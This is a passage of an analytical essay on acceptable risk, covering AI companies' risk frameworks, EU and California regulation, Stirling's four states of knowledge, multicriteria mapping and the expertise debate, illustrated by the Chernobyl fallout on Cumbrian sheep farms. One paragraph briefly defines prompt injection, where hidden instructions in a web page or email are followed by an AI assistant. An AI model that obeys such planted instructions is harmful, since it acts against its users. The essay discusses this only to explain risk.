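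Older industries have limits of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American rule of thumb that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The usual approach to such limits requires an operator whose risk falls in between to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable.

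AI companies could fairly reply that they have almost no record of accidents, unlike the aviation industry, so any probability they gave for a pandemic started with a model's help would be partly a guess. But a company that releases a model has accepted some probability of disaster, whether or not it writes the number down. If it does, other people can at least object that the number is too high. The company could also give a range, or a rough upper bound on the chance of a scenario it describes in words.

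### What risk managers have not settled

Setting a numerical risk limit would not resolve everything. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management for frontier AI, and several of the unsolved problems they list are about acceptable risk. They deliberately offer no solutions. One contributor also worked on the SaferAI study, so the two works are not wholly independent.

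Capabilities are an imperfect stand-in for risk, which also depends on conditions outside the model. A model's knowledge of pathogens is more dangerous if laboratory equipment is cheap and several groups want to carry out an attack, but testing the model reveals neither condition. Capability thresholds are even less suitable for harms such as discrimination, because a system with modest abilities can treat thousands of people unfairly.

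Companies also disagree about what to compare a model with. Many measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to some baseline. The baseline may be what people can do without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If each new model may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, eight successive releases could all pass while the risk more than doubles. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect, in which danger grows across the industry without any single step looking alarming.

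Fortune (2025) reported that, under its revised framework, OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also allowed comparisons with competitors to justify a release.

The case for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if its dangerous capability is already available everywhere, and that a fixed limit could send customers to a less careful company. A fixed baseline keeps the point of comparison from drifting as new models are released, but it does not address the competition. OpenAI now uses one, judging whether a model helps novices make known biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic still allows arguments from marginal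 risk, but when they play a major role in a decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

Combining risks raises further problems. Suppose a company accepts a yearly chance of up to 1 in 1,000 for each of four independent kinds of catastrophe. A model that just meets all four limits has about a 1-in-250 chance each year of causing at least one. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly judge risks one at a time and don't examine the total. There is no obvious common scale for financial losses from cyberattacks, deaths from a pathogen and a general loss of trust in what people read. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should block an otherwise safe and useful model.

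Anthropic now has to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is more honest than pretending that benefits play no part, but it requires the company to judge how much its own product benefits the world. Cost-benefit analysis, the standard method for such comparisons, works poorly under deep uncertainty or when harms can't be expressed in money.

More research would help with some of this, for instance by showing how much a model speeds up an attacker, but research alone seems unlikely to settle the rest. Ziosi and colleagues name the people best placed to work on each problem. Their list for defining acceptable risk includes affected members of the public as well as developers, standards bodies and researchers.

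### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Companies that provide these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds more detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process that the European Commission organised. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. They have to send a framework to the Commission's AI Office, set criteria for accepting risk, and include a safety margin for errors and later improvements in a model. They also have to monitor models after release, give their reasons for deploying them and, under certain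 conditions, bring in outside evaluators.

The Code therefore requires companies to have a limit but lets them choose it. They may express their estimates in numbers or in words such as "moderate" and "critical". Two companies could accept very different chances of the same disaster and both describe the remaining risk as moderate.

California's law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework, which also has to cover models they use only internally, and then follow it. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The legislature made one value choice itself by setting another severity threshold. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.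 The law requires companies to explain how they deal with such risks but does not forbid them from taking those risks.

Penalties for breaking one's own framework give the public a way to hold companies to their commitments, but they may also give company lawyers a reason to keep those commitments vague. A company can break a promise to stop at a definite point, but probably not a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

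Even so, the new rules have changed what at least one company examines. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and said that it would handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring use. None of the three areas of capability that the revised framework tracked covered manipulation. The Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI's 2026 framework, which it wrote to meet the European and Californian rules, includes it again. However, OpenAI decided how strictly to treat this risk. It calls its approach "exploratory", has not set levels of capability as it has for the other risks, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

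### The charge of a democratic deficit

Critics argue that arrangements like these let private bodies make public decisions. They first made this complaint about technical standards. Under the AI Act, if a company follows an official European standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through committees of experts. In a 2021 analysis of the draft Act, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that much of the real rule-making would happen in these committees, and that the European Parliament would have no binding veto over the standards.

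For example, the Act requires the makers of hiring software to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but it doesn't define that level. A standards committee might specify how often such software may wrongly reject disabled applicants. The committee would then in effect be deciding how much unfairness applicants have to put up with, even though the limit would look like a technical test. Large companies can pay staff to attend meetings for years, while a charity for disabled people might manage to send someone to a few of them. Most applicants would never hear that the committee existed.

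One defense of delegating the risk limits for frontier AI is that elected legislatures chose to do it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the AI Act, and California's legislature passed SB 53. They delegated the details because few legislators could write a good test for dangerous biological knowledge, and because a test written into a statute would soon be out of date. They can also take the power back. Delegation is normal in other fields. The Federal Aviation Administration, rather than Congress, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures in aircraft, and few people think this is undemocratic.

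This is a good answer to the claim that nobody authorised the experts, but it works less well for frontier AI companies than for aviation officials. The Federal Aviation Administration is a public agency that doesn't sell aircraft and applies the same limit to every manufacturer. The European and Californian rules let companies set the limits for models that will earn them money if they pass. The AI Office can question a company's criteria, which makes the European system easier to defend than California's, but it has no public numerical limit to compare them with. The voters who elected the legislature never learn what probability of catastrophe anyone has accepted on their behalf.

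Anthropic concedes part of the critics' case. In its policy, the company says that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It would prefer rules to be consistent across countries, so that companies cannot gain by moving to the most lenient one.

One weakness in the critics' case is that wider participation would not improve the risk estimates. If a parliament set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a company could still meet it on paper by choosing optimistic assumptions. It might be sensible for the legislature, or a public agency answerable to it, to set the limit, while specialists design the tests and outside reviewers check them. This would work only if the specialists could show whether a given model is above or below the limit. They often cannot do so yet,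 because there have been hardly any accidents to count and the people who design the tests call them subjective.

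## What risk estimates cannot settle

Specialists may be unable to show that a technology is within a risk limit because too few accidents have occurred to estimate its risk, because they disagree about what counts as harm, or because they haven't thought of the harm that eventually occurs. The technology policy scholar Andy Stirling sorts these difficulties into four states of knowledge, and more testing helps with only some of them.

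### Four states of knowledge

A risk assessment needs a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, asks how confident people are about each of these, which gives four combinations:

| | Confident about outcomes | Not confident about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
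| **Not confident about probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

The labels describe how people regard their knowledge, so two competent assessors can put the same question in different cells.

Under **risk**, assessors can define the possible outcomes and have good grounds for assigning them probabilities. Airline safety and the spread of familiar diseases usually qualify. An AI example is software that sorts job applications. Its owner could measure how often it wrongly rejects qualified people, and that rate would remain a fair guide as long as the jobs and applicants stayed much the same. Conventional risk assessment, including the expected-loss formula, suits such cases.

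Under **uncertainty**, the outcomes are clear but the probabilities have no firm basis. The economist Frank Knight distinguished uncertainty from risk in 1921, reserving "risk" for what people can measure. The cattle disease BSE, which spread through British herds in the 1980s, became a case of uncertainty once scientists suspected that people could catch it from beef. They could describe the outcome, a fatal brain disease, but had no human cases from which to calculate its likelihood. The chance that a released AI model will help someone start a pandemic is uncertain in the same way. Suitable methods include giving ranges instead of single figures, working through optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, and changing one assumption at a time to see whether the preferred decision changes.

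Under **ambiguity**, people disagree about which outcomes matter or what they mean. Stirling's main example is genetically modified (GM) crops. Some opponents feared for human health, and others for wildlife, small farmers' livelihoods or control of the food supply by companies that owned the patents. Even a perfect forecast of the crops' effects would not have settled which concern should come first. Ambiguity can persist even once the outcome is known. If a chatbot uses accurate arguments to persuade thousands of people to change their votes, one observer may call this manipulation and another informed debate, although both accept the same figures.

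The label "ambiguity" fits its cell a little awkwardly, since it is hard to be confident about the probability of an outcome when nobody has agreed how to define it. It works best when people know what will happen, or what has happened, but disagree about whether it is bad. Regulators can also create ambiguity by asking different questions. "Is this safe?" and "Is this worse than what is already on sale?" can lead to opposite decisions about the same product, as the AI companies' arguments over marginal risk show. Scenario workshops and multicriteria mapping, described below, are two methods for bringing such differences into view.

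Under **ignorance**, some of the outcomes have not occurred to anyone. The early regulators of CFCs had no reason to consider damage to the ozone layer at all, which is different from underestimating its probability. In *Towards innovation democracy*, Stirling (2014) also places the early history of BSE here, since how it spread was at first an unknown unknown. BSE moved from ignorance to uncertainty when people began to suspect the danger. A problem can therefore change state as people learn, and learning can make assessors less confident.

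Prompt injection is an AI example of a hazard that assessors were once ignorant of. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an AI assistant follows them. Early language models only continued text and could not read email or act on it, so their assessors had little reason to list this hazard. It is an example only in hindsight, because people who can name a hazard are no longer ignorant of it.

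People cannot test for harms they have not imagined, but they can choose options that leave room to recover from them. Stirling recommends favouring technologies whose effects are reversible and whose institutions can change course, and supporting several approaches at once in case one fails. A company that runs an AI model only on its own servers can withdraw it if it causes unexpected harm, but cannot take back model weights that people have already downloaded. Listening to a wide range of people also helps, since the early warnings about CFCs and BSE came from outside formal risk assessment.

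Surprises can also be good. Stirling acknowledges that the laser had no known use for a long time. Ignorance is therefore a poor reason to stop a technology altogether, but a reasonable one to avoid irreversible commitments.

### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians would deny that uncertainty differs from risk. In the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, which they revise as evidence arrives. A scientist who has no accident records to consult still finds some events more likely than others, and could express this by saying which bets they would accept. Stirling quotes a text on risk analysis for the claim that "it is always possible to obtain a probability".

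An invented version of the BSE decision shows what is at stake. Suppose a government doesn't know whether infected beef can harm people, and faces these total costs, in any unit that combines money and illness:

| Policy | If beef is harmless | If beef infects people |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0 | 300 |
| Ban the riskiest parts | 40 | 150 |
| Ban all beef | 100 | 100 |

Several decision rules work without probabilities. A pessimist compares the worst cases and bans all beef, which can't cost more than 100. An optimist compares the best cases and bans nothing. A third rule minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is the extra cost of a policy compared with the best choice in hindsight. The largest possible regret is 200 with no ban, 100 with a total ban and 50 with a ban on the riskiest parts, so this rule favours banning only those parts.

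A Bayesian would say the government should estimate the chance that beef infects people. One scientist puts it at 10 per cent. The expected costs are then 30 with no ban, 51 with a partial ban and 100 with a total ban, so the government should impose no ban. Another scientist puts the chance at 60 per cent. The costs are then 180, 106 and 100, so the government should impose a total ban. If the government averages the two estimates to 35 per cent, the costs become 105, 78.5 and 100. It would then choose the partial ban, which neither scientist's estimate supports.

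Stirling replies to the Bayesians that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but that these cannot produce a single objective total. He is right in this example. Both scientists have consistent beliefs and have calculated correctly, and no human cases exist to show which of them is closer to the truth. Whoever combines their estimates makes a further judgement by averaging them, so an official who reported only the final 78.5 would be presenting a judgement as a measurement.

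His answer doesn't show that the probabilities are useless, and he accepts that calculation can "serve" an assessment under uncertainty so long as it does not "drive" the assessment. With these costs, a partial ban is cheapest for any probability between about 21 and 55 per cent. Scientists whose estimates all fell within that range could agree on the policy even if they disagreed about the probability. If some estimates fell outside the range, the government would at least know which disagreement mattered and what to study next. New evidence would also tend to bring the estimates closer together.

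The Bayesians are also right that declining to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A minister who bans all beef either thinks the chance of infection is above about 55 per cent or gives the worst case more weight than a comparison of expected costs would. Others can challenge the decision more easily if the minister says which. So despite Stirling's criticism, there is still a case for asking AI companies to state a risk tolerance, provided they explain the assumptions behind their estimates.

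The Bayesian method has the most trouble with ignorance. An assessor can assign a 5 per cent probability to "something else", but has no sensible way to estimate how much damage it would do.

### What Arrow's theorem proves

In *Nature* in 2010, Stirling concluded that a definitive "science-based" decision is a contradiction in terms under ambiguity, when people define or rank outcomes differently. He relied on a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which he took to mean that no form of analysis can guarantee a uniquely best answer in such cases.

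Arrow's theorem concerns ways of combining several people's rankings into one collective ranking. It applies when there are at least three options. Arrow set out conditions that seem hard to refuse:

- The method has to produce a consistent collective ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
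- No single person's ranking always prevails.

He proved that no method can meet all of them. Majority voting shows how the trouble arises. Suppose three people have to decide when a company should release an AI model:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release now | Staged release | Delay |
| B | Staged release | Delay | Release now |
| C | Delay | Release now | Staged release |

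A and C prefer releasing now to a staged release. A and B prefer a staged release to delay. But B and C prefer delay to releasing now, so the preferences form a cycle and each option loses to another in a majority vote.

The theorem applies only to rankings, which ignore how strongly people feel, and this weakens Stirling's use of it. If people could state the strength of their preferences on a common scale, an analyst could add these up and find the option with the highest total. Whether one person's "strongly" equals another's is disputed, and an analyst who treats them as equal is making a value judgement, though it may be a reasonable one.

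The circle also arises only with an unusual mix of opinions. The three options run from fast to slow, and most people probably have a favourite speed and like the others less the further they are from it. C is an exception who likes both extremes better than the middle. If everyone fit the pattern and the number of voters were odd, one option would always beat each of the others in a majority vote. Even when opinions form a circle, people can still reject a fourth option that they all consider worse than the other three.

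The theorem applies to parliaments and citizens' assemblies as much as to expert committees, so it gives no reason to prefer public participation to expert analysis. Stirling's simpler argument, which doesn't need the theorem, is better. He points out that toxicology cannot determine whether an injury to a child matters more than an injury to an adult, or whether a harm to workers matters more than the same harm to the public.

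### Opening up and closing down

When the evidence supports several answers, advisers can close down the decision by giving decision-makers a single recommendation, or open it up by presenting several defensible options with the assumptions and values that favour each. Stirling (2008) argued in *"Opening up" and "closing down"* that expert analysis and public participation can each do either. For example, a citizens' panel that has to reach a consensus may hide disagreements as thoroughly as a risk assessment that ends in one figure.

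Stirling's best evidence for opening up is his comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy. Many of the studies gave a very narrow range of uncertainty or none, so each looked conclusive. Taken together, their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, by the STEPS Centre, which Stirling helped to lead, points out that interested parties therefore have strong incentives to choose assumptions that give the results they want.

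The 63 studies may not have been equally good, and a careful reviewer might have narrowed the range by finding mistakes in some of them. But a minister who saw only one study could not have known that others gave different estimates.

Opening up need not prevent a decision. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets one interest rate, yet its reports describe what individual members recommended and why. A 2003 British scientific review of GM crops, on whose panel Stirling served, was closer to the disputes that interest him. It reported gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and gave "neither a red nor a green light" to the technology. By his account, supporters and critics worked together more easily because neither side had to defeat the other. But the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and by 2010 the government had not used this approach again.

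The main danger is that advisers will be too generous in judging which interpretations are reasonable enough to include. A poorly supported claim then appears equal to a well-tested one, and a minister can pick whichever is convenient. Stirling replies that a single definitive answer is easier to manipulate, because the pressure that shaped it stays hidden. This is plausible, though much of his evidence comes from his own experience on advisory committees.

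### How multicriteria mapping works

Multicriteria mapping is a method for exploring a range of views on a decision while keeping track of who holds each one. A researcher usually interviews one participant at a time, for about two to three hours. The *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* by Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025) divides the work into five steps.

1. **Options.** The researchers define a few core options that every participant assesses, so that they can compare the results. Participants can add options of their own.
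2. **Criteria.** Each participant chooses the factors by which to judge the options, such as cost or public health. They can also set a principle that no benefit can outweigh, and rule out any option that breaks it.
3. **Scores.** The participant gives every option two scores on each criterion, one under pessimistic assumptions and one under optimistic assumptions, and explains the difference.
4. **Weights.** The participant decides how much each criterion matters compared with the others.
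5. **Review.** The software calculates a ranking. The participant can go back and change any earlier step if the result doesn't reflect their view.

The calculation is a weighted sum:

**Overall score = Σ (weight of a criterion × score on that criterion)**

The software first rescales the scores so that the worst on each criterion becomes 0 and the best becomes 1. A weight therefore expresses how much the gap between the worst and best options on a criterion matters, which can differ from how important the criterion is in general. Someone may care more about health than money, but still give money the larger weight if the options differ greatly in cost and barely in their effects on health.

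Suppose two people assess the release of an AI model on two criteria, benefit and safety. To keep the example simple, they agree on all the scores. A business customer gives benefit a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. A security researcher gives benefit 0.2 and safety 0.8. For releasing the model now, the customer's pessimistic result is (0.7 × 90) + (0.3 × 20) = 69, and the optimistic result is (0.7 × 90) + (0.3 × 60) = 81. The same calculation for the other options gives:

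| Option | Benefit | Safety | Customer's result | Researcher's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 90 | 20–60 | 69–81 | 34–66 |
| Staged release | 60 | 50–70 | 57–63 | 52–68 |
| Delay | 20 | 70–90 | 35–41 | 60–76 |

(Both criteria run from 20 to 90, so leaving out the rescaling doesn't change the order.)

The customer's ranges don't overlap. Releasing now scores at least 69 and a staged release at most 63, so no safety finding within the expected range would change the customer's preference. The researcher's ranges do overlap, so evidence could change the researcher's preference. If tests showed that releasing now deserved a safety score of 60, a staged release 60 and delay 70, the researcher's overall scores would be 66, 60 and 60, and the researcher would also prefer immediate release.

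If tests instead gave immediate release a safety score of 20, the researcher would score it at 34, below both alternatives, while the customer would still put it first with 69. They would agree on every fact in the table and disagree only about how much safety matters compared with benefit, which no further test of the model could settle. They might still persuade each other. For example, the researcher might describe what an attack would do to a hospital's patients, but a customer persuaded by this would be changing a priority rather than correcting an estimate.

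An analyst could close the decision down by averaging the two people's results. If the analyst used the midpoint of each range, immediate release would score 62.5, staged release 60 and delay 53. The analyst would then recommend immediate release, and readers of the recommendation would not know that the researcher ranked that option last. The full map shows that both people rank staged release second, so a decision-maker might prefer it as a compromise. Coburn and colleagues warn against using the method merely to produce one combined ranking.

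The manual calls the gap between one person's optimistic and pessimistic results uncertainty, and the differences between people's results ambiguity. This distinction is useful but imperfect. Two people may give different scores simply because one of them knows more, so the interviewer has to record the reasons. Raven, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) did this in *Unpacking sustainabilities in diverse transition contexts*, a study of solar power and urban transport in India and Thailand, by asking participants to talk through the assumptions behind each pair of scores.

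The researchers also keep considerable influence because they choose whom to interview, define the core options and later decide which participants share a "perspective". A map that left out the people most exposed to a technology could omit the most important objection and still look open.

### Mapping the dispute over GM crops

The first multicriteria mapping project examined the dispute over GM food in Britain. Stirling worked with Sue Mayer of GeneWatch, a group critical of the technology, and Christine Drury, then strategy director of the consumer goods company Unilever, which paid for the research in 1999. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* page reports that they interviewed twelve leading figures in the debate. The participants compared GM and non-GM ways of growing oilseed rape (Stirling and Mayer, 2001, *A novel approach to the appraisal of technological risk*).

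This comparison differed from ordinary regulation, which would have asked whether one GM crop was acceptably safe. The study produced a set of rankings, stated the conditions each depended on, and gave no overall verdict on GM crops. Mayer and Stirling (2004), in *GM crops*, concluded that whoever chooses the questions determines the answers. They argued that experts should not be the only ones to choose the questions and comparisons.

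Several civil servants told Stirling that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" for making policy. But when he presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she immediately saw the value of having the different perspectives in front of her. He concluded that the obstacle had been the people around the decision-maker. This is one anecdote from the method's inventor, and a minister's approval doesn't show that the map changed a decision. The twelve interviews could show why well-informed people disagreed, which was the study's purpose, but not how common each view was.

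Later researchers have used the method on a larger scale. A European study of policies against obesity interviewed more than 180 people about 12 strategies, from food labelling to changes in farm subsidies. Coburn, Bone and colleagues (2021), in *Appraising research policy instrument mixes*, asked people in six European countries how governments should encourage diagnostic tests that help to manage drug-resistant infections. The mapping revealed common ground between groups and countries as well as differences. The University of Sussex lists published studies on subjects from wastewater to climate engineering, but none on AI. It is unclear how well the method would work for options that change every few months.

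### Post-normal science

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, reached a conclusion similar to Stirling's from a different starting point. In 1993 they proposed post-normal science for policy problems in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The name refers to Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they all accept. It also refers to normal policy-making, in which officials assume that specialists can supply a sufficient basis for a decision.

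One problem that led to the idea was the "zero-infinity" dilemma, which concerns events with a tiny probability and almost unlimited damage. Suppose a disaster would kill a billion people. If its yearly probability is one in a million, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year. If it is one in 100 million, the expected loss is 10. An assessor could not tell from any accident record which probability is right, yet the choice between them could determine whether a government acts.

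Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted an "extended peer community" to examine the evidence in such cases. Scientists normally rely on other specialists to check their work. An extended community would also include people who live with the problem and can judge whether the research addresses it. The farm workers in the herbicide dispute would have been suitable members.

In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, Amodio applies the idea to AI. She argues that the EU's AI Act contradicts itself because it recognises that AI systems are dynamic and unpredictable, but supervises them through risk categories, conformity assessments and technical standards, which assume that assessors can know and control the hazards. She prefers UNESCO's approach, whose assessment methods involve wider participation and treat an AI system as part of the society that uses it. Her criticism is stronger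 for general-purpose models, whose uses are hard to predict, than for narrower systems such as hiring software, where a regulator could learn a good deal by testing for wrongful rejections.

A serious criticism of post-normal science is that it offers no clear test of who belongs in the extended community or what they are competent to judge. The farm workers were experts on spraying, but this did not qualify them to judge whether the herbicide had caused a particular illness. A company that wants to avoid regulation can also present itself as an affected party and insist that the facts are uncertain, as tobacco companies did for decades. Funtowicz and Ravetz could answer that open discussion would expose weak claims from any side, but discussion takes time, and they intended their approach for urgent decisions. The approach would work better if its users said which questions each participant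 can help answer.

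## The dispute over expertise and public judgement

Deciding which questions belong to experts and which to the public requires some view of what the public can judge. Scientists and officials have often assumed that people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, and that better explanations would win them over. Critics call this the deficit model, because it attributes opposition to a deficit of knowledge. One critic, the sociologist Brian Wynne, who helped to publicise the herbicide dispute, complained in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that the Royal Society's 1985 report on public understanding of science had treated the problem this way.

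The deficit model has some empirical support. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues pooled 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more scientific facts tended to view science more favourably. But the relationship was weak and varied between technologies, so teaching everyone more science would probably settle few disputes about particular products.

### What people mean by risk

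In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from smoking to nuclear power. This work became known as psychometric research because it measured perceptions on numerical scales. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while a group of risk experts ranked it twentieth.

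When the researchers asked how many deaths each item would cause in an average year, the League's members gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all, whereas the deficit model implies that they must have greatly overestimated the deaths it caused. Their risk ratings depended on other things. People rated a risk higher if they dreaded it or could not control it, if it might kill many people at once, or if it fell on people who got little benefit from it. They also worried more about unfamiliar hazards with delayed effects. The experts' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths.

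The expected-loss formula leaves out fairness, so someone can object to an unfairly distributed risk without having miscalculated it. The League's members and the experts were therefore partly answering different questions. The samples were small, with only 15 experts, but many later studies found similar patterns.

Slovic's group also found that people overestimated deaths from tornadoes and floods and underestimated deaths from strokes and diabetes. The likely reason is that dramatic deaths are easier to remember. A defender of expert control could reasonably ask how much of the public's dread comes from mistakes like these.

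### Errors or values?

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, thought that much of the public's disagreement with experts about risk came from error. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he emphasised two sources of error. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The other is probability neglect, in which people who feel strongly about an outcome pay little attention to its likelihood.

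Sunstein illustrated probability neglect with an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. The researchers asked people what they would pay to avoid losing $20. The typical answer was $1 if the chance of the loss was 1 per cent and $18 if it was 99 per cent. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical answers at the same probabilities were $7 and $10. If voters treat cancer or terrorism like the shock, they may demand almost as much protection from a tiny risk as from a large one.

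Sunstein, like Breyer, favoured giving power to expert agencies. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Sunstein wanted to shift as much power as possible to insulated agencies, whose staff would reason slowly and deliberately rather than react by intuition, as the public did.

Dan Kahan, Slovic, John Gastil and Donald Braman (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that Sunstein had overlooked cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's view of a good society. For example, a person who prizes free markets has a reason to doubt that a factory is dangerous, because the danger would justify regulating it, while a person who distrusts big business has a reason to believe that it is. This could explain why people's fears differ along political lines, whereas a mental shortcut that everyone shares should mislead them all in much the same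 direction.

Kahan (2008) later contrasted the "irrational weigher" account of emotion, in which fear is a substitute for careful thought, with the "cultural evaluator" account, in which fear expresses what a danger means to someone with particular values.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argued that worldviews affect experts' risk assessments as well as the public's. A 1992 survey by Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic had already found that toxicologists in industry considered chemicals safer than those in universities and government did. The survey could not show whether the jobs had changed the toxicologists' opinions or whether people with those opinions had chosen the jobs.

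Sunstein (2006) answered in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited rationality. People pick up beliefs about danger from those around them, and these beliefs can easily be false.

Kahan's later research helps decide between them. In a 2012 survey of about 1,500 Americans, he and his colleagues found that people with opposed worldviews disagreed about climate change most sharply when they were good at science and mathematics. If hasty thinking caused the dispute, the best reasoners should have disagreed least.

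A further experiment tested how people read evidence. Some participants saw invented results for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Only 75 per cent of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't, but the cream can look effective because 223 users improved. Participants who were good with numbers were more likely to notice the difference in rates. Other participants saw the same kind of table with labels about gun control and crime. In that group, the numerate participants did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. Attempts to repeat this experiment have had mixed results.

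These findings count against the deficit model and against Sunstein's hope that careful reasoning would remove the conflict, but they don't show that the public is right. A person who misreads a table for political reasons has still misread it, as Sunstein's reply implies. A rough test is whether someone would still object if they had accurate information. If learning the true dose of a chemical would end a parent's worry, the parent had made a factual mistake. But a parent who would still object because the factory never asked the neighbours is making a claim about fairness, which more toxicology would not answer.

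The best evidence suggests that training protects experts' judgement within their own field. In a 2016 study by Kahan and colleagues, judges with opposing worldviews mostly agreed on how to interpret statutes in cases that divided the public. The same judges disagreed along cultural lines about risks such as climate change. This supports relying on specialists for questions they have trained to answer, but not for deciding how much risk a society should accept.

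Braman and his co-authors themselves offered perhaps the best defence of Sunstein's programme. If every safety rule becomes a vote on whose way of life the law endorses, politics may become bitter and intolerant, and dry cost-benefit analysis could prevent this. That works only while people accept the analysis as neutral. Once they suspect that it rests on a hidden choice about values, they are likely to distrust the analysts as well.

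### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Wynne studied a case in which experts lost trust in this way, partly because they got the facts wrong. In early May 1986, thunderstorms deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident on Cumbria, in north-west England, and other British uplands. The government said there would be no effects. But on 13 May officials found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

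Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why the scientists expected three weeks to be enough. A lamb excretes about half of its caesium every 12 days, so after 21 days the level in such a lamb should be:

**1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 450 becquerels per kilogram**

The calculation was correct provided that the lamb took in no more caesium. The scientists believed that the soil would trap the caesium and new grass would be clean, but they had based this on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium chemically. Upland soils are mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass took it up again and the sheep ate it. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite.

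This threatened to ruin the hill farmers, who earned most of their year's income by selling lambs before the valley grass ran out. Officials advised them to keep the lambs longer, on the cleaner valley pasture. The farmers knew that a full flock would strip the pasture, and one said it would be "a desert in days". The ewes would be in poor condition for breeding, so by waiting the farmers could also lose next year's lambs. One official suggested feeding the sheep straw, though hill farmers had never seen a sheep eat it.

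Scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce the contamination. They spread different amounts of it on fenced plots and compared the sheep that grazed there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored this warning but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

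Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex where there had been a serious fire in 1957. Government scientists said they could rule this out by comparing two forms of caesium. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old fallout contains about ten times as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained about twice as much. The scientists presented this evidence as conclusive, but later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers who doubted the scientists' certainty were therefore right to do so, even though Sellafield was not the source of all the caesium.

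Wynne concluded that the farmers judged scientific claims partly by how the institutions making them had behaved. This was sensible, since they could not test the caesium themselves but could check whether earlier predictions had come true and whether anyone admitted mistakes. They also saw how uncertain the measurements were. When an inspector tested one flock, 13 or 14 sheep failed, but only three failed a second test.

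The case is weaker as evidence that local people understood the contamination better than scientists. The farmers knew about sheep and grazing, not the chemistry of caesium in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had foreseen the soil problem and that the government had ignored them, so consulting a wider range of scientists might have prevented the biggest error. *Woolly thinking in the field*, Times Higher Education's hostile review of a later book on such cases, called it hardly surprising that local people struggled with the science and distrusted experts, but accepted that the scientists had ignored the farmers' advice about the trial.

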